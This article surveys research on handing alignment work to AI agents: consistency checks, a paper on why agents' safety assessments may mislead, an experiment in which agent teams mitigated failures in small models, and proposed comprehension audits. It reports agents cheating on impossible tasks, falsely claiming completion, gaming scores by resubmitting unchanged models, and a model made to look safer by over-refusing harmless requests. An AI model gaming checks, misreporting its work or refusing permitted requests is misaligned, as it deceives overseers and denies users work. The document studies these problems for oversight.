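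A passed check is much weaker evidence than a failed one. It shows only that the tester found no contradiction among those particular answers, and a forecaster who always predicts rain in the desert would pass every time. Passing many varied checks may still be a good sign in a model that nobody has trained to pass them, since the more consistent models that Paleka and colleagues tested also tended to be more accurate.

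Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster answering 50% to every question passes the negation and paraphrase checks. Training that rewarded only those checks could therefore produce a useless model with a perfect score on them.

Fluri and colleagues found an early sign of this problem with prompting alone. When they told GPT-4 to think about the opposite of each question before answering, its failure rate fell from 10.9% to 2.9% on negation but rose from 12.5% to 17.3% on paraphrases. The instruction improved performance on the check it mentioned without making the model more consistent in general.

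Developers could keep some checks out of training and use them only for testing. ArbitrageForecaster's improvements didn't reliably carry over to other checks, which suggests that checks left out of training would still find mistakes. Paleka and colleagues also suggest training a second model to look for questions on which the forecaster will contradict itself. This would make it harder for the forecaster to pass by learning a few tricks, but it could still learn to make forecasts that are consistent and wrong. Passing a check after such training would therefore be even weaker evidence of accuracy, though failing one would still prove a mistake.

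## Alignment research done by AI agents

Calling a new model safe is a forecast, and developers can't safely test it by releasing the model and watching what happens, because if they are wrong the model could cause the harm they had ruled out. Alignment research tries to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, and to find out before release whether they will. Developers hope to hand much of this research to AI agents, because people may be too slow to keep up with the models.

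*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and Irving, UK AI Security Institute, May 2026) describes how AI agents might do alignment research. Each generation of agents does research on the next and helps produce an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next model isn't scheming (secretly and strategically pursuing a goal of its own). If the probability is high enough, the developer deploys the new model, which then helps assess its successor.

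Bowkis and colleagues worry that the plan could fail even if no agent intends any harm, because the research could look convincing but reach a wrong conclusion. They set aside two other ways it could fail. The first agents could already be scheming and sabotage the research, or nobody might find a way to make the next model safe, in which case the developer would at least know.

### Tasks that people judge badly

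A crisp task has clear criteria of success. For example, experts agree on whether a proof is correct or whether the code for an experiment works. A fuzzy task, typically something like working out what a research paper implies, has no such criteria. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. People recognize a picture of a bus when they see one, even though it is hard to specify exactly what makes it a picture of a bus. The problem is the hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks mentioned earlier, on which people tend to make the same mistakes.

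Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, an invisible medium that most nineteenth-century physicists thought light travelled through. Polling more physicists in 1880 would only have confirmed the mistake. Physics recovered because researchers could keep testing the idea, and nobody was in danger while they were wrong. In alignment research, an overly optimistic assessment could lead people to deploy a dangerous model before anyone finds the error.

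A safety assessment involves at least two tasks without ground truth. One is deciding what a measurement implies. Researchers can't give a model a real chance to cause a catastrophe just to see whether it would, so they rely on honesty tests, probes of the model's internal activity and experiments on weaker models. They then judge how much the results reveal about the model they are assessing. The other is combining many uncertain results into one estimate.

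Research that makes models more capable has fewer of these problems, because developers can usually measure the effect of a change. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note for the institute's alignment team, argues that agents may therefore speed up capabilities research more than alignment research.

### Why an agent's errors may be harder to find

Human researchers also make mistakes on these tasks. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why an agent's mistakes may be harder to catch.

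The first is training on human approval. Suppose an agent makes two kinds of error equally often, and reviewers catch 90% of one kind and 10% of the other. Training that penalises the errors they catch will mostly remove the first kind. The agent then makes fewer errors overall, but reviewers miss most of the remaining errors.

Agents may also make mistakes that no person would make, so reviewers don't think to look for them. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested.

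Copies of one agent share the same training, so many of them may make the same mistake. They can also produce more studies than people can read carefully, and those studies can depend on each other in more ways. The argument that a very capable model is safe may eventually rely on concepts that people can't follow.

Some of these errors already occur. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported that it had finished 29% of the time. People can still catch many such errors fairly easily. Bowkis and colleagues predict that agents' errors will become harder to find than people's, but their paper has no experiment that compares the two.

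### Ten studies and one assumption

Even if every study is correct, people can combine them wrongly. Suppose a developer starts with even odds that a model is safe, and ten studies each produce a result that is twice as likely if the model is safe as if it is dangerous. If the studies are independent, each one doubles the odds of safety, which end at 2^10 (1,024) to 1, and the chance that the model is dangerous is about 0.1%. If all ten rest on the same observation, it should count only once, so the odds are 2 to 1 and the chance of danger is one in three.

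Most collections of studies fall somewhere between these extremes. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that all assume the same theory of how models behave. Suppose this theory has a 90% chance of being right, and that if it is wrong, a dangerous model would produce the same ten results as a safe one. The odds of safety are then

1 / (0.9 / 1,024 + 0.1) ≈ 9.9

to 1, and the chance of danger is about 9%. The 0.1 is the chance that the theory is wrong, and it keeps the odds below 10 to 1 however many more studies the agents produce under the same theory. Testing the theory itself would help far more. If new evidence raised confidence in it from 90% to 99%, the odds would rise to about 91 to 1.

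This calculation is easy once someone has noticed the shared assumption and quantified it. Some overlaps are obvious, such as two papers using the same technique. Others are harder to notice, such as biases that the reviewers share or flaws in a reward model used to train all the agents. Comparing the studies two at a time can also miss a connection. For example, if you toss two fair coins and record whether they match, any two of the three results are independent of each other, but knowing two tells you the third.

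The connections between studies can also change. If a new model learns to influence its own training, every study that assumed it couldn't becomes unreliable at once. A developer could simplify the problem by relying on a few key studies, but would then have to trust whoever chose them, possibly an AI agent.

### Agents against ten alignment failures

There is good evidence that agents can already do useful alignment research when they have a score to improve. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes an experiment in which teams of five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on ten alignment failures, one at a time, in small open models with roughly two to seven billion parameters.

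An agent proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any results. It then trained the model for about 30 minutes and sent it to a separate program for scoring. The agents shared their findings and kept working for up to 48 hours. They weren't allowed to use test data or copy answers from a stronger model, and another copy of Claude checked their code for violations.

The researchers tested each failure on three to five benchmarks and measured what share of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method closed on each. They combined these shares with a geometric mean, which penalizes uneven progress. A method that closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks gets 40%, compared with 57% under an ordinary average, and a method that makes no progress on one benchmark gets zero.

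| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a flawed measure of the goal | 96% |
| Deception | Says what it knows to be false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in text it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with harmful requests in disguise | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group affect what it writes | 60% |
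| Privacy violation | Reveals personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

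Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety. The ideas addressed seven of the failures, and people had up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the people had to submit their ideas without testing them, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed a check that the model had kept its general abilities. A second attempt might well have fixed that, so Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

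A fairer test of what human guidance adds compared 30 runs that started from the human ideas with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well.

### Which scores to trust

The scores in the table are the weakest evidence, because the agents spent up to two days trying to raise them. In a separate run, Chen and colleagues scored a team on only one prompt-injection benchmark. The team's best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark but only 2% on a second, and made the model worse on a third. Scoring on several benchmarks at once makes such narrow success harder.

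A better test is Petri, an auditing tool in which one model invents new conversations to provoke a failure and rates the worst behaviour from 1 (safe) to 10. The researchers didn't use these conversations to develop or choose methods in the main experiment. The chosen methods did better than the untrained models on almost every failure, but the improvement varied a lot. For prompt injection, the rating fell from 8.7 to 2.1 in three-turn conversations. For deception, it fell only from 7.5 to 5.7, about 28% of the way to a perfect 1, although the same method had closed 82% of the gap on the benchmarks.

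A method from the middle of the deception leaderboard did as well in the audit as the winner. The agents' later work may therefore have raised the benchmark scores without making the model any more honest. Chen and colleagues audited too few methods to be sure.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 both held the audit's conversations and rated them, and other Claude models did the research and checked the code. If Claude models tend to overlook the same kind of deception, all of these checks could miss it.

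The check on general abilities was also loose, rejecting a method only if a score dropped by more than about 11 to 13 points. Instruction following declined in all ten winning models, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them.

The clearest warning comes from a larger run, in which agents tried to fix ten failures at once in a model with 32 billion parameters. The highest-scoring attempt got 48 points, and the best one the researchers accepted got 22. The model from the highest-scoring attempt had become safer partly by refusing more harmless requests. The researchers could reject it because they had expected this trick and measured it, but they would have counted a trick they hadn't anticipated as progress.

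They also caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged model to get a higher score by chance. None of these attempts became a reported method.

In another experiment, closer to the plan that Bowkis and colleagues describe, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a somewhat more capable model. Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the safety gap with only about 2,400 training examples, while Anthropic's full alignment training closed 72% in the released model. But this time the agent was trying to improve the Petri rating, so the audit was no longer an independent test.

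The experiment shows that agents can reduce failures that people have already identified and can measure. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the result may not carry over to research that is hard to supervise, and that some failures have no benchmark because they are new or were too minor in weaker models to warrant one.

### How much of the research can people test?

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith argues that there is a "real shot" at doing so, and that evaluating the research is one of the main difficulties. The essay divides research by how people judge it. In "number-go-up" research, such as the August experiment, they check whether a score has improved. In normal science, they run experiments and test predictions. In conceptual research, which includes philosophy and long-range forecasting, they can only think about an argument and debate it. People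 have a good record of judging normal science and a much weaker one of judging conceptual research. A safety assessment is at least partly conceptual, because somebody has to decide what the experiments show as a whole.

Carlsmith proposes automating the testable research first. Agents could then run a huge number of experiments on ways of evaluating the rest. The agents would only need to match the best human experts, and people have a better chance of judging work at that level than superhuman work. But people may not know whether an AI is trying to get its research right, as they usually do with a colleague. Experts also disagree about which existing alignment research is any good.

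Bowkis and colleagues are less hopeful about starting with the testable part, because experiments also involve many fuzzy decisions. An agent that tests a model for bad behaviour has to choose which behaviour to look for, how to set up the situation and how to present the results. A poor choice makes the experiment weaker evidence, even though it may not show up in any score.

Carlsmith takes some comfort in companies' strong commercial reasons to solve evaluation problems in other sciences. A commenter on the essay at LessWrong, an online forum, replies that developers can always fall back on an objective measure such as revenue to judge capabilities, but that alignment has no equivalent.

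### Training on tasks that people can check

If people can't judge the hardest alignment work, developers could train agents on tasks that people can judge and hope the skill carries over. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, makes a general case for this in Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026). Early language models trained on a narrow range of text did poorly on other kinds, but began to generalise when developers trained them on text from across the internet. Amodei expects the same from reinforcement learning as developers move from maths competitions to code and many other tasks. He already sees "substantial generalization from things that verify to things that don't", but has a little doubt about tasks such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* mostly agrees, but adds that models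 tend to do worse outside their training range.

Bowkis and colleagues reply that success on fuzzy tasks such as writing is weak evidence, because people are good at judging writing and developers can train on their judgements directly. The hard cases are those that people judge wrongly.

In one example, a developer wants an agent to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. Nobody can reliably grade such designs, so the developer trains the agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests. The agent might learn a lot about what makes models honest. But if the existing tests are bad at detecting dishonesty, the agent may only learn how models behave in bad tests. The developer would have trouble noticing this, since it would require judging the agent's designs.

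Carlsmith suggests testing generalisation in steps. If training on easy physics problems also makes a model better at medium ones, that is some evidence that it will do well on hard ones that nobody can grade. As with any stand-in task, the result may not carry over to the real one. Bowkis and colleagues think developers would need either a theory that reliably predicts how training generalises, or a better way to judge the hard task itself.

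### Oversight that can combine evidence

Scalable oversight methods, such as debate and splitting a question into smaller ones, aim to improve judgement of the hard task. Bowkis and colleagues expect some of the smaller questions to remain fuzzy. One might be how far results from a small model, deliberately trained to misbehave, apply to a large one. Splitting would still help if each part were easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often this is true in alignment research.

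The second obstacle is combining the answers. Debate was designed for arguments in which each step follows from earlier ones, so a judge can reject the whole argument after finding one bad step. A safety assessment instead combines probabilities that depend on each other. The judges could assess all ten studies in the earlier example correctly and still arrive at odds of 1,024 to 1 when the correct odds were 2 to 1. Existing methods have no good way to prevent this.

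### Tests on finished research

To make progress on either approach, researchers need hard-to-supervise tasks with known answers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using research that people finished after a model's training data ended. The researchers know how the project turned out, but the model can't have read about it. They propose several experiments:

- Give an agent the notes, code and meeting records from partway through a finished project, and compare how it continues with what the human team did.
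- Have non-experts work with agents to solve a problem that experts have already solved, and see which ways of working together lead to the right answer.
- Ask agents to forecast groups of related events, to see whether they take the connections into account.
- Have one team use an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers, while another team tries to find them with an agent's help.

Carlsmith proposes a similar test in which physicists who don't know string theory use an AI to reproduce recent results in it.

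These tests would be much closer to real alignment research than school maths problems are. But because they use finished projects, they leave out work that people couldn't finish, and the accepted result may itself be wrong. For example, a test based on the physics accepted in 1880 would have penalised an agent for doubting that the aether existed. The failed probes in the experiment on misleading human judges suggest that errors an agent hides on purpose may also differ from those it makes by accident.

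Bowkis and colleagues also suggest giving people less to read. An agent would condense a large body of research into a few new studies, and would be scored on how well another agent could predict the original conclusions from them. People could check a few studies more carefully than hundreds, and would have fewer connections between them to work out.

### Auditing what people understand

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, October 2026) proposes testing whether the people responsible for AI-made research understand it, because people can't catch errors in research they haven't understood. An independent auditor picks a piece of research, studies it, then calls in the team at short notice for a meeting similar to an oral exam. The team has to explain how the work was designed, how the code behaves and why they made the main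 decisions. They can use AI to find and display material, but not to answer the questions.

At least one person on the team must be able to answer questions about each important point. If the team fails, the developer must pause any release that depends on the work until the team understands it. Repeated failures would lead to stronger measures, such as withdrawing earlier releases.

A modest number of audits could reveal a widespread problem. If teams don't understand a quarter of their projects, auditing 17 randomly chosen projects gives a 99% chance of finding at least one that its team doesn't understand (1 − 0.75^17). If the share is only 5%, the same chance requires 90 audits.

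Bodkin and colleagues found signs that people are paying less attention to each piece of code. In open-source AI projects, reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code changes fell between early 2024 and June 2026, by 64% for changes with signs of AI use and by 54% for the rest. This evidence is indirect, since a reviewer can understand code without commenting on it, and it may not apply to the leading companies' own code.

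No company has tried the audits yet. They would address some of the reasons that agents' errors are hard to find, especially the amount of research and the use of arguments that people can't follow. They would help less with mistakes that people share with the agents, because a team can understand a study thoroughly and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. The proposal also doesn't require teams to explain why a model behaves as it does, since nobody can fully do this. That is reasonable for an exam, but it leaves out much of what a safety assessment needs to establish.
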